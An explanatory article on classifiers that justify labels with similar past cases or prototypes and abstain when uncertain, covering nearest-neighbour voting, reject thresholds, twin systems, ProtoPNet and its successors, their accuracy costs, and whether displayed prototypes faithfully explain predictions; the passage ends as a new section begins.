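# Explaining classifiers by past cases, and letting them abstain when uncertain

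## What are case-based explanation and abstention?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a tumour scan as benign or malignant. A designer can add case-based explanation to a classifier, so that it shows, next to its answer, earlier examples with known answers that resemble the new input. A designer can also add abstention, which researchers also call the reject option, so that the classifier can give no answer when its answer would be too likely to be wrong.

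An ordinary classifier does neither, and returns a label in the same form whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of abstention, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) consider this a drawback wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and give medical diagnosis and engineering as examples. A classifier that abstains on doubtful inputs can pass them to a human expert, who is still spared from judging the rest.

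### Classifiers, embeddings and softmax probabilities

Developers build a classifier from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Each labelled example is a past case, and a new input to be labelled is an instance. If the classifier is a neural network, training adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the network's outputs match the labels on most of the training set. The network can then run without the past cases. They have shaped the weights, but nobody can read them off by looking at the weights.

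A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced near the end is the input's embedding. Training tends to give inputs of the same class similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how alike the inputs are. Two scans that differ in nearly every pixel may have similar embeddings. This similarity depends on the task the network was trained for, and may not match a radiologist's judgment.

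The last layer turns the embedding into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes and scores z₁ and z₂, the softmax probability of the first class is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)). Scores of 4 for malignant and 1 for benign give malignant a probability of about 0.95. This calculation does not guarantee that 95 of every 100 tumours with these scores are malignant.

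Part of the problem is that the probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, so the tumour classifier, given a photograph of a shoe, still divides all the probability between benign and malignant. The probabilities also depend on the size of the scores. Doubling them to 8 and 2 raises the probability of malignancy from 0.95 to 0.998, even if only the brightness of the picture changed.

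*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) turned this second observation into a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction brings the softmax probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. The same technique can still produce high-confidence predictions on images.

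How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) presents the failure as partly an artefact of the simple, low-dimensional examples used to illustrate it. A magnified input there is just a training example scaled up, and it is not obvious that a handwritten digit with brighter pixels should count as foreign to the training data. On this view, a deep network filters its input for the features its task requires, so an unfamiliar image may show few of those features, or an odd combination of them, and get a lower probability.

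The highest softmax probability is informative, but relying on it alone is unwise. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measures how far an instance's full list of softmax probabilities lies from the average list among correct predictions of that class. On two standard sets of small images, correct predictions on familiar kinds of input clustered more tightly around those averages. A confidence score is any number that ranks instances by how likely the prediction is to be right. The top softmax probability is the most obvious one, and this distance is another.

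### Reasoning from past cases

The idea of solving a new problem by recalling an old one came into artificial intelligence from the study of human memory. *Case-Based Reasoning*, a review of the field, traces the idea to Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's 1977 work on "scripts", the stored general knowledge that lets people know what to expect in a restaurant or a doctor's office. *CBR in Context* distinguishes two motives the field has had from the start, to model how people reason and to build more effective software.

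Both are visible in CYRUS, a program that Kolodner described in a doctoral thesis under Schank at Yale, *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (1980). CYRUS stored events in the lives of two American Secretaries of State, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, and answered questions about them in English. It grouped events into categories such as diplomatic meetings and state dinners, recorded once what the events in a category had in common, and indexed each event by how it differed from that norm. A user asked whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, the wife of Israel's prime minister. CYRUS had no list of her meetings to search, so it inferred that such a meeting would have taken place on a social political occasion, searched for one, and found a state dinner in Israel in January 1980.

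CYRUS retrieved past cases but did not use them to decide or justify anything. In law, people justify decisions by citing precedent. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presented HYPO, a program that argues about trade secrets. HYPO describes each case along "dimensions", aspects that strengthen or weaken one side. For example, a plaintiff's claim is weaker the more outsiders they disclosed the secret to. Given a new dispute, HYPO looks for precedents that share its dimensions and treats those with the greatest overlap as most on point.

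HYPO then argues in three steps. In one example, the maker of a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors accuses a competitor of stealing its design. HYPO first cites *Midland-Ross* for the defendant, because the plaintiff in that case had disclosed its secrets and lost. It then responds for the plaintiff that the one in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, while this one told only a handful, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite telling 6,000. Finally, it responds for the defendant that the recipients in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while nobody had done so in the new dispute. The court in the real lawsuit behind the example also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

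HYPO produces a set of competing arguments rather than a verdict, because Ashley and Rissland held that case-based reasoning is adversarial and seldom yields one right answer. Most case-based explanation in machine learning does much less. It shows a person the past cases most similar to the instance and leaves the person to work out which differences matter.

The simplest version predates the name. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges (1951) considered how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from when nothing is known about the shape of either distribution. The standard methods of the time assumed some shape, often a bell curve, and could go badly wrong if the assumption was false. Fix and Hodges proposed pooling the samples from both populations, drawing a region around the new observation just large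 enough to hold k of them, and counting how many of the k came from each population.

In a k-nearest-neighbour vote, an instance takes the label that most of its k nearest neighbours, the past cases closest to it, have. Fix and Hodges proved that as the samples grow, and k grows more slowly, the procedure comes to agree with the best rule that could be chosen with exact knowledge of both populations. This guarantee does not apply to a finite collection of past cases.

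Explaining a label with this method takes no extra work, because the neighbours are the reason for the label and anyone can look at them. The same search works on the embeddings of a neural network. Some networks make the comparison part of the prediction by using prototypes, which are past cases, or parts of them, that stand for many similar ones.

### Declining to answer

Abstention began with machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision in which the machine could either name a character or reject it. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold.

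In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) describe the modern form of abstention, which has two components. One predicts a label, and the other uses whatever information is available, such as the estimated probabilities or the instance itself, to accept or reject the prediction. A classifier that abstains when its confidence score falls below a threshold is a selective classifier.

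Two numbers describe how such a classifier performs. Coverage is the share of instances that it labels, and selective risk is its error rate on those instances. For example, a classifier might get 10 of 100 tumours wrong if it had to label them all. When allowed to abstain, it labels 80 and gets 4 of those wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%, half the original error rate. It leaves 20 tumours unlabelled, 14 of which it would have labelled correctly. Those 20 still have to be dealt with, and passing them to a person, another model or a further test is called deferral.

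### Three tumours and five neighbours

Suppose a hospital keeps embeddings of past tumours with confirmed diagnoses, and a program compares each of three new tumours with its five nearest neighbours. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of distance are arbitrary.

| | Vote (malignant–benign) | Malignant share of the vote | Share with nearer cases weighted more | Average distance to the five |
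|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour A | 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Tumour B | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| Tumour C | 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 |

The plain vote labels all three tumours "malignant". The label is well supported for tumour A, whose five neighbours are all close and all malignant. It is a confident instance, though five cases are a small sample. If only 70% of tumours in that region were malignant, five chosen at random would all be malignant about one time in six.

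Tumour B is just as close to its neighbours, but they disagree. The two benign cases lie at distances of 0.5 and 0.6, and the three malignant ones at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its distance lowers the malignant share to 0.39 and changes the label from malignant to benign. Dalitz (2009) reviews this variant among several others in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. A label that depends on how the votes are weighted deserves little trust. Tumour B is an ambiguous instance because it lies between the classes, where benign and malignant tumours produce similar scans.

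Tumour C's vote is unanimous, like tumour A's. All five neighbours are malignant, so weighting their votes doesn't change the result. Only the last column sets tumour C apart, as its nearest neighbours are nine times as far away. This distance makes it an unfamiliar instance, which might be a rare tumour absent from the hospital's records or the product of a faulty scanner.

The vote ignores distance, even though distance is important. Dalitz traces this to the theory that justifies reading the vote share as a probability. The theory applies in the limit of infinitely many past cases, where the nearest case is at distance zero and distance adds no information, but real collections are finite. The vote share also has the same defect as softmax, because it must add up to one over the known classes. In Dalitz's field, the recognition of symbols in historic prints, a fragment of a broken symbol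 belongs to no class but still gets a full set of votes. Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve this, because the training set doesn't show what unknown things look like.

A selective classifier therefore needs two checks to catch both B and C. The first is a threshold on the vote share, which Martin Hellman proposed in 1970. With this threshold set at 0.8, the classifier withholds the label for tumour B but still labels tumour C. The second is a threshold on distance, which Dalitz calls a distance reject. Set at 3, it catches C but not B.

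The two kinds of doubt call for different responses. More past cases of the same sort will not settle tumour B, because they would only show more exactly how the classes mix in that region. Hendrickx and colleagues say such overlap can be understood as the result of missing features, which suggests a different kind of test, perhaps a biopsy. For tumour C, more examples of whatever it is would help a great deal. Statisticians call the uncertainty about tumour B aleatoric, after the Latin word for dice, and the uncertainty about tumour C epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge.

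Real cases are less clear-cut. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for its task, even though the classes may be distinct and a better model would separate them. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also include mislabelled training examples. If tumour B's two benign neighbours were labelled benign by clerical error, the 3–2 vote would reflect bad records and be weak evidence about the tumour. A doctor who can look at the two cases might notice the mistake, which is one reason to show the cases.

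The hope behind combining the two ideas is that the same past cases can show a person why the classifier gave its answer and help the classifier decide when to give none. This seems easy with the nearest-neighbour vote, which depends only on the five cases and their distances. In a neural network that gets its label from softmax, the neighbours come from a separate search and may have little to do with how the network arrived at the label. The cases could also mislead a doctor, since five malignant tumours shown next to tumour C would look like overwhelming evidence unless the screen made clear how far they were from C.

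## How does a neural network decide by comparing an instance with past cases?

In a built-in design, the network measures how similar the instance is to stored cases and computes the label from those similarities. Most neural networks do not decide this way. A separate program can search for similar cases after an ordinary network has chosen its label, which gives an after-the-fact explanation. The label does not depend on that comparison, even though the program can show a doctor the same pictures as a built-in design.

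### Finding cases after the decision

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call the after-the-fact design a "twin system". A neural network makes the predictions, and a nearest-neighbour program working on the same dataset supplies the cases. In their example, a network trained on past house sales predicts the price of a new house, and its twin retrieves a similar house that sold for a similar price. The search uses a measure, taken from the network, of how much each feature matters. Otherwise, the twin might retrieve houses that share a feature the network doesn't use.

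The earliest twin systems Keane and Kenny found date from 1999 and came from a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. One of the group's measures, sensitivity, sets an input feature to zero and records how much the prediction changes, averaged over the training set. If predicted prices barely change when the number of rooms is set to zero, that feature gets little weight in the search. The same weights apply to every house. In the group's later tests, weights fitted separately to each query did markedly better. The idea spread slowly, and Keane and Kenny found only 21 distinct twin systems among the 1,102 search results they checked.

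In a deep network, the features to compare are the entries of the embedding. Most programs compare embeddings directly. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) instead multiply each entry by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and compare the products. The last layer adds these products to get the class's score, so two cases with similar products got similar scores for similar reasons.

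Weighting the entries of an embedding can change which past case is closest to an instance. Suppose an embedding has two entries, which are (3, 5) for the instance, (3, 1) for past case P and (1, 5) for past case Q. Q is closer to the instance, at a distance of 2 compared with 4 for P. But if the weights connecting the entries to "malignant" are 2 and 0.1, multiplying each entry by its weight gives (6, 0.5) for the instance, (6, 0.1) for P and (2, 0.5) for Q. P is now closer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 4 for Q, because P differs from the instance only in the entry that has little effect on the label.

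Such a search can help explain mistakes. In one of Keane and colleagues' examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieves a training image of a 1 that lies close to it in the embedding. Comparing the two images shows how the error might have arisen.

The after-the-fact design does not change the network, so it does not reduce its accuracy and works on networks already in use. But Keane and Kenny say it succeeds only if the network is reasonably accurate, the borrowed weights reflect what the network computes, and the user knows enough to see how the neighbours relate to the instance. The condition about the weights is the hardest to check, and even the products above describe only the last layer.

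Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, object that an explanation created separately from the prediction can change with the method used to produce it. They argue that it may be easy to create several convincing but conflicting explanations of one prediction, none of them the real reason for it. They instead designed a network that can reach a label only through its prototypes.

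### A network with a prototype layer

Li and colleagues demonstrated the design on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The network's encoder compresses each picture's 784 pixels into an embedding of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns an embedding back into a picture. Together, the encoder and decoder are called an autoencoder.

The embedding then goes to the prototype layer, which holds 15 prototypes. Each is also a list of 40 numbers, random at the start and adjusted during training. The layer computes the squared distance from the instance's embedding to each prototype. For each digit, a final layer multiplies the 15 distances by that digit's weights and adds them up, then passes the ten totals through softmax. Since the prototypes have the same form as embeddings, the decoder can turn them into images, most of which look like real handwriting.

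Because the layer measures distance rather than similarity, a prototype that looks like a 0 has a negative weight, −25.66, for the class "0". The farther a picture is from this prototype, the more points it loses for "0". The right digit tends to win because the others lose more. For one test image of a 6, the three prototypes that look like sixes were at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, and the other twelve were at 0.70 or more. The network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

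Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and weights together to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss has four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification error, and minimizing it pushes the network towards correct labels. R is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each training picture and what the decoder makes of its embedding. Including R helps ensure that the drawings of the prototypes can be trusted. R₁ is the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training example, averaged over the prototypes. Keeping it small keeps every prototype close to a real example. R₂ is the squared distance from each training example to the nearest prototype, averaged over the examples. Keeping it small ensures that every part of the data has a prototype nearby. The λs control how much each term counts, and Li and colleagues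 set all three to 0.05 for the digits.

They tested R₁ and R₂ by removing them, using computer-rendered cars seen from 11 angles, with the angle as the label. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without R₂, some prototypes were nearly alike, and the prototypes together did not cover the data.

Even with all four terms, a prototype is not quite a past case. The car prototypes all had the same averaged colour, since colour is irrelevant to the angle, and the training set may not contain any such car. A prototype's role is also not always obvious from its picture. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its strongest negative weights are for 7 and 8. Li and colleagues interpret it as shared by the three digits, which seems reasonable, but someone shown only the picture would probably not guess that.

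### ProtoPNet: comparing parts of a picture

The decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) removed it in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of pictures instead of whole pictures, much as a birdwatcher might point to a head or a wing bar. They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the usual test for such networks.

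ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own embedding that describes one patch of the picture. It has ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype has the form of a single cell's embedding. For every prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

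The constant ε is a small positive number that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.1, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. Similarity therefore differs only slightly between a poor match and a terrible one, but rises sharply when a patch is nearly identical to the prototype. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the picture. The cell with the highest similarity also shows where to draw a box on the photograph.

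Training has three stages. In the first, the rest of the network learns while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss combines the classification error with two other terms. One draws at least one patch of each training picture towards a prototype of the pictured species, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Together, these two terms discourage prototypes of features that many birds share.

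The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. Each prototype then represents part of a real past case, which the program can show without a decoder. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this replacement does not change a correct prediction if its lead over the runner-up is large enough. The main assumption is that the prototypes do not move far, which the first stage is designed to ensure.

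In the third stage, the program refits only the final weights. It uses a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it has no woodpecker parts".

When Chen and colleagues gave the trained network a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it computed a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a prototype of that species' head, and 4.392 between the wing and a prototype wing. For each species, it multiplied these and the other similarities by their weights and added up the results. It then picked the species with the highest total.

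*This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey, lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the decision is a simple weighted sum, it rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third is an empirical question, and critics have disputed it.

### One prediction worked by hand

Suppose a hospital trains a small ProtoPNet on tumour scans, with two prototypes for each class. The third stage of training has brought the weights between each prototype and the opposite class to zero. All the numbers below are invented, and ε is again 0.0001.

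| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant: ragged edge | 0.02 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Malignant: bright specks | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Benign: smooth edge | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Benign: even texture | 0.10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

"Malignant" gets 5.7 points and "benign" 3.1, and softmax turns these scores into a malignancy probability of about 0.93. The explanation is the table itself, with a picture of the matching patch beside each row.

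A radiologist can see that the label depends on the ragged edge. If she decides that this edge is a scanner artefact and strikes out its row, "malignant" drops to 1.0 point and the label becomes "benign". In a twin system she could also reject a neighbour, but the label would not change, because the neighbour was not used to produce it.

If the weights to the opposite class had stayed at −0.5, each match would also count against that class, giving "malignant" 4.2 points and "benign" 0.6. The label would be the same, but the explanation would need eight entries instead of four. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, there are 400,000 weights, too many for anyone to read.

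### Fewer prototypes and shorter sums

Much of the later work tried to shorten the table. One approach is to share prototypes between classes, since a dozen species may have the same black wing. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, describe several versions of this approach. ProtoPShare lets different classes use the same prototype, ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a binary tree, and ProtoPool learns which classes should use which prototypes from a common pool. But sharing may make the individual comparisons harder to follow. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, cite a user study in which ProtoPool's shared prototypes were significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet's.

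PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, changed the calculation. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes its steps. The network again produces a grid of embeddings, but each entry in an embedding now represents one prototype. At each location, softmax divides the patch into shares among the prototypes, and one prototype tends to get nearly all of it. The network keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the picture, then multiplies these values by weights that cannot be negative and are mostly zero.

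*MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which uses PIP-Net as a comparison on chest X-rays, likens it to a scoring sheet on which a pattern can add points for a class but never subtract them. Its version of PIP-Net has 768 prototypes in total for all classes. PIP-Net's zero weights are an advantage for anyone who wants a complete explanation. As *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out, every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet slightly influences every class, whereas in PIP-Net the few prototypes with non-zero weights for a class give its score exactly.

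*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a different way to train the network, in which the first step needs no labels. The program makes two altered views of the same image patch, and training pushes the network to assign both to the same prototype. This is meant to make the prototypes represent recognisable parts of objects rather than incidental differences in lighting or position. The second step trains the whole network using class labels.

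PIP-Net has no projection stage. A prototype is a position in a list of numbers, and the program illustrates it with the training patches that score highest there. The sum that decides the class is exact and short, but the past cases only illustrate the prototypes and aren't part of the calculation. If the illustrations have nothing obvious in common, the sum doesn't help much. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

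ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT and ProtoS-ViT use prototypes with vision transformers, a newer type of network in which each patch's embedding can draw on every other patch in the picture. ProtoS-ViT works with a transformer that has already been trained and leaves its weights unchanged.

### Prototypes for networks that already exist

The best networks are now pretrained on very large datasets, and retraining them to make their decisions explainable takes a lot of computation, so leaving the network unchanged has become attractive. ProtoQuant, a method by Janusz and colleagues, keeps the pretrained network frozen except for its final layers, which it replaces.

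The method first builds a "codebook" of prototypes, usually about ten times as many as the classes. Without using labels, the program assigns each patch embedding from the training pictures to the closest prototype and moves that prototype towards the embeddings assigned to it. A new final layer then scores the classes as PIP-Net does, with competition between prototypes at each location and no negative weights. In one comparison, freezing the network cut the time for a pass through the training data from 22 seconds to 11.5. The prototypes are learned points that lie among real patches, and the program illustrates each one with its nearest training patches, which may come from several classes.

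ProtoSSL keeps the projection stage. Song and colleagues designed it mainly for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals have many ECGs, but often without the labels a new task requires. The network learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled recordings by training to give two recordings from the same patient similar patterns of similarity to the prototypes.

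For each diagnosis in a labelled task, the program scores each prototype by how much more strongly it responds to recordings with that diagnosis than to those without it, relative to how much its responses vary. It then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis to maximize the total score. This took about 70 seconds with 72,475 labelled recordings. The program replaces each assigned prototype with the most similar segment of a real recording with that diagnosis, and makes its prediction using a weighted sum. Developers can keep the encoder frozen or train it further on the new task.

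*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps its prototypes fixed while the network trains. It reserves five entries of its output for each class before training starts. As in PIP-Net, the entries compete at each location, and the network keeps each entry's highest value. After rescaling these values, the network picks the class whose five entries have the largest sum. The prototypes are fixed so that the network doesn't have to learn good features and good prototypes at the same time, each shifting as the other changes. Training takes one stage and needs no extra loss terms. But OPAL is case-based only in a loose sense, because it never compares the instance with a stored case and shows patches from other pictures only to illustrate what an entry responds to.

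### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

In 2026, using prototypes still lowers accuracy, though on many datasets the loss is now small. The table shows the percentage of test pictures labelled correctly by prototype models and by the same kind of network without prototypes. ImageNet is a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, much broader than the bird set.

| Model and source | Dataset | Underlying network | With prototypes | Without |
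|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype layer, Li and colleagues | MNIST digits | Small convolutional network | 99.22 | 99.23 |
| ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues | CUB birds | VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues | CUB birds | ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| PIP-Net, in Janusz and colleagues | CUB birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 88.4 |
| ProtoViT, in Janusz and colleagues | CUB birds | DeiT-Small | 85.4 | 86.9 |
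| ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | CUB birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.86 | 80.85 |
| ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 82.87 | 84.14 |
| OPAL, Carretero and colleagues | CUB birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 |

The early results on simple pictures don't show clearly whether a prototype layer affects accuracy. Li and colleagues' network classified 93.5% of the rendered cars correctly with the layer and 94.2% without it, a difference of one car among 154 test pictures. On bird pictures, which are harder to classify, ProtoPNet lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points, although it raised accuracy for the two oldest networks that Chen and colleagues tried.

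OPAL appears to have improved performance instead of reducing it. Across nine networks and five datasets, it matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points. The plain networks are the reason I would not put much weight on this result.

ConvNeXt-Tiny without prototypes scores 84.2% on the birds in Carretero and colleagues' tests and 88.4% in Janusz and colleagues' tests. In Carretero and colleagues' tests, the two larger ConvNeXt versions also score lower on the birds than the smallest one, which suggests that their training recipe did not suit the plain networks.

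The largest gain was on a set of car photographs, where OPAL raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.9% to 84.3%. Janusz and colleagues got 89.0% from a plain ResNet-50 on the same dataset. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but OPAL's advantage may owe more to a weak baseline than to its prototypes. Both papers also give PIP-Net's score on the birds as 84.3%, but this is 4.1 points below the plain network in one paper and 0.1 points above it in the other.

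ProtoQuant's comparison is more demanding because its plain networks are stronger. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scores 0.8 points lower than the plain network on birds and on dogs, 0.1 lower on flowers, and 0.2 higher on cars. On ImageNet it loses between 0.6 and 3 points, depending on the network. This is far less than the 13 points that InfoDisent, an earlier method for frozen networks, lost on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

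The ECG results show the same pattern. Song and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random recording with a diagnosis above a random one without it. On EchoNext, a structural heart disease dataset, frozen ProtoSSL scored 0.810, and the same encoder pretrained without prototypes scored 0.824. ProtoSSL scored lower on four of the six datasets and very slightly higher on the other two. The gap can be much wider when labels are scarce. With 256 labelled recordings from the CODE-15% dataset, ProtoSSL scored 0.790, compared with 0.887 for the encoder pretrained without prototypes.

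Using more prototypes can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it makes the explanation longer. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% on the birds by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, which means up to 30 prototypes per species. ProtoSSL closed the accuracy gap on EchoNext by going from 14 prototypes per diagnosis to 83, which uses 996 of the 1,000 in its bank. Limiting ProtoQuant to ten prototypes per class cut its accuracy on the birds from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further training after the cut brought it back to 86.1%. A model can therefore give short explanations and lose just a point or two of accuracy, but only if the developers train it to work with so few prototypes.

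## Do the cases shown really account for the prediction?

Researchers often call networks with built-in prototypes "interpretable by design", because the complete weighted sum is a faithful explanation, where faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed. But a person sees only small pictures of the few prototypes with the highest similarities, and guesses from them what the network found. The explanation can become less faithful when the program shortens the sum, and again when the person interprets the pictures.

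### The cases shown may not settle the label

Two instances can have the same displayed prototypes and still get different labels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an imaginary network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photo 1 | Similarity, photo 2 |
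|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor's total** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal's total** | | | 115 | 115 |

If the program shows only the strongest match, both photos get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. But the network labels the first bird a royal and the second an emperor.

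An explanation is sufficient for a label if the classifier gives that label to every possible input that meets the explanation's conditions. Soria and colleagues call such an explanation an abductive latent explanation. "Latent" means that its conditions concern the input's embedding, whereas earlier explanations of this kind listed pixels.

When the strongest prototypes are displayed, their similarities are known exactly, and no other prototype can have a similarity above the lowest one shown. The algorithm starts by displaying only the strongest prototype. For each rival class, it then gives every undisplayed prototype the permitted similarity that most favours the rival. This is the lowest displayed similarity if the prototype has a larger weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and zero otherwise. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient.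 If not, the algorithm adds the next strongest prototype and repeats the test.

In the first penguin photo, if the explanation shows only the royal's beak, the other four similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 points and royal gets 120, so the label is not guaranteed. The next strongest prototype is the emperor's neck patch, at 3, and adding it limits the remaining three similarities to at most 3. The worst case is now 81 points for emperor and 95 for royal, so these two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, the losing class, but it belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak that evidence was.

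Real networks need far more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted the average number a sufficient explanation required. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny everyday pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed, all labels | Needed, correct labels | Needed, wrong labels |
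|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | no errors sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A display of ten prototypes is therefore too short on average for every dataset except the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations of these networks are misleading. That is hard to dispute for the birds or CIFAR-100, but it goes too far for correctly labelled cars, because many explanations could need ten or fewer prototypes even though the average is 12.3.

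More accurate networks seem to need fewer prototypes. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, describes an earlier bird network that labelled 68% of test photographs correctly and needed 427 prototypes on average. The newer one labels 84% correctly and needs 239, which is still far more than anyone would read.

Geometry can shorten some explanations. If a patch is 1 unit from prototype A, and A is 5 units from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from B. Stating one distance therefore limits many others. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7. On the bird images, an explanation in this form listed 671 pairs of patches and prototypes for a correct label, and all 98,000 possible pairs for a wrong one. The reader would also have to know how far apart the prototypes are.

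Soria and colleagues accept that nobody can interpret an explanation with hundreds of prototypes. They prefer a sufficient explanation to a short one, and suggest that the network may be the reason the explanations are so long. If prototypes of different classes lie close together in the embedding, a short list cannot rule out the other classes. OPAL, the method with prototypes fixed in advance, is meant to keep classes apart by placing their prototypes at right angles to one another. Its current form gives every class the same number of prototypes and cannot share one between classes. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too rigid when some classes are more varied than others.

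Sufficiency is also a very strict standard. The worst case can combine similarities that no photograph would produce, such as a perfect emperor's beak and a perfect royal's beak on one bird. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on what a guarantee for real photographs would require. People give insufficient explanations all the time. "It's a royal penguin because of its beak" is a reasonable answer if the listener can assume that the rest of the bird looks normal. A short display can serve the same purpose if readers take it as a list of the strongest matches, not a proof.

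### A match in the embedding may not look like a match

A picture of a past case helps only if patches that are close in the network's embedding look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person are close in the embedding. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested both requirements on ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs and found that both can fail.

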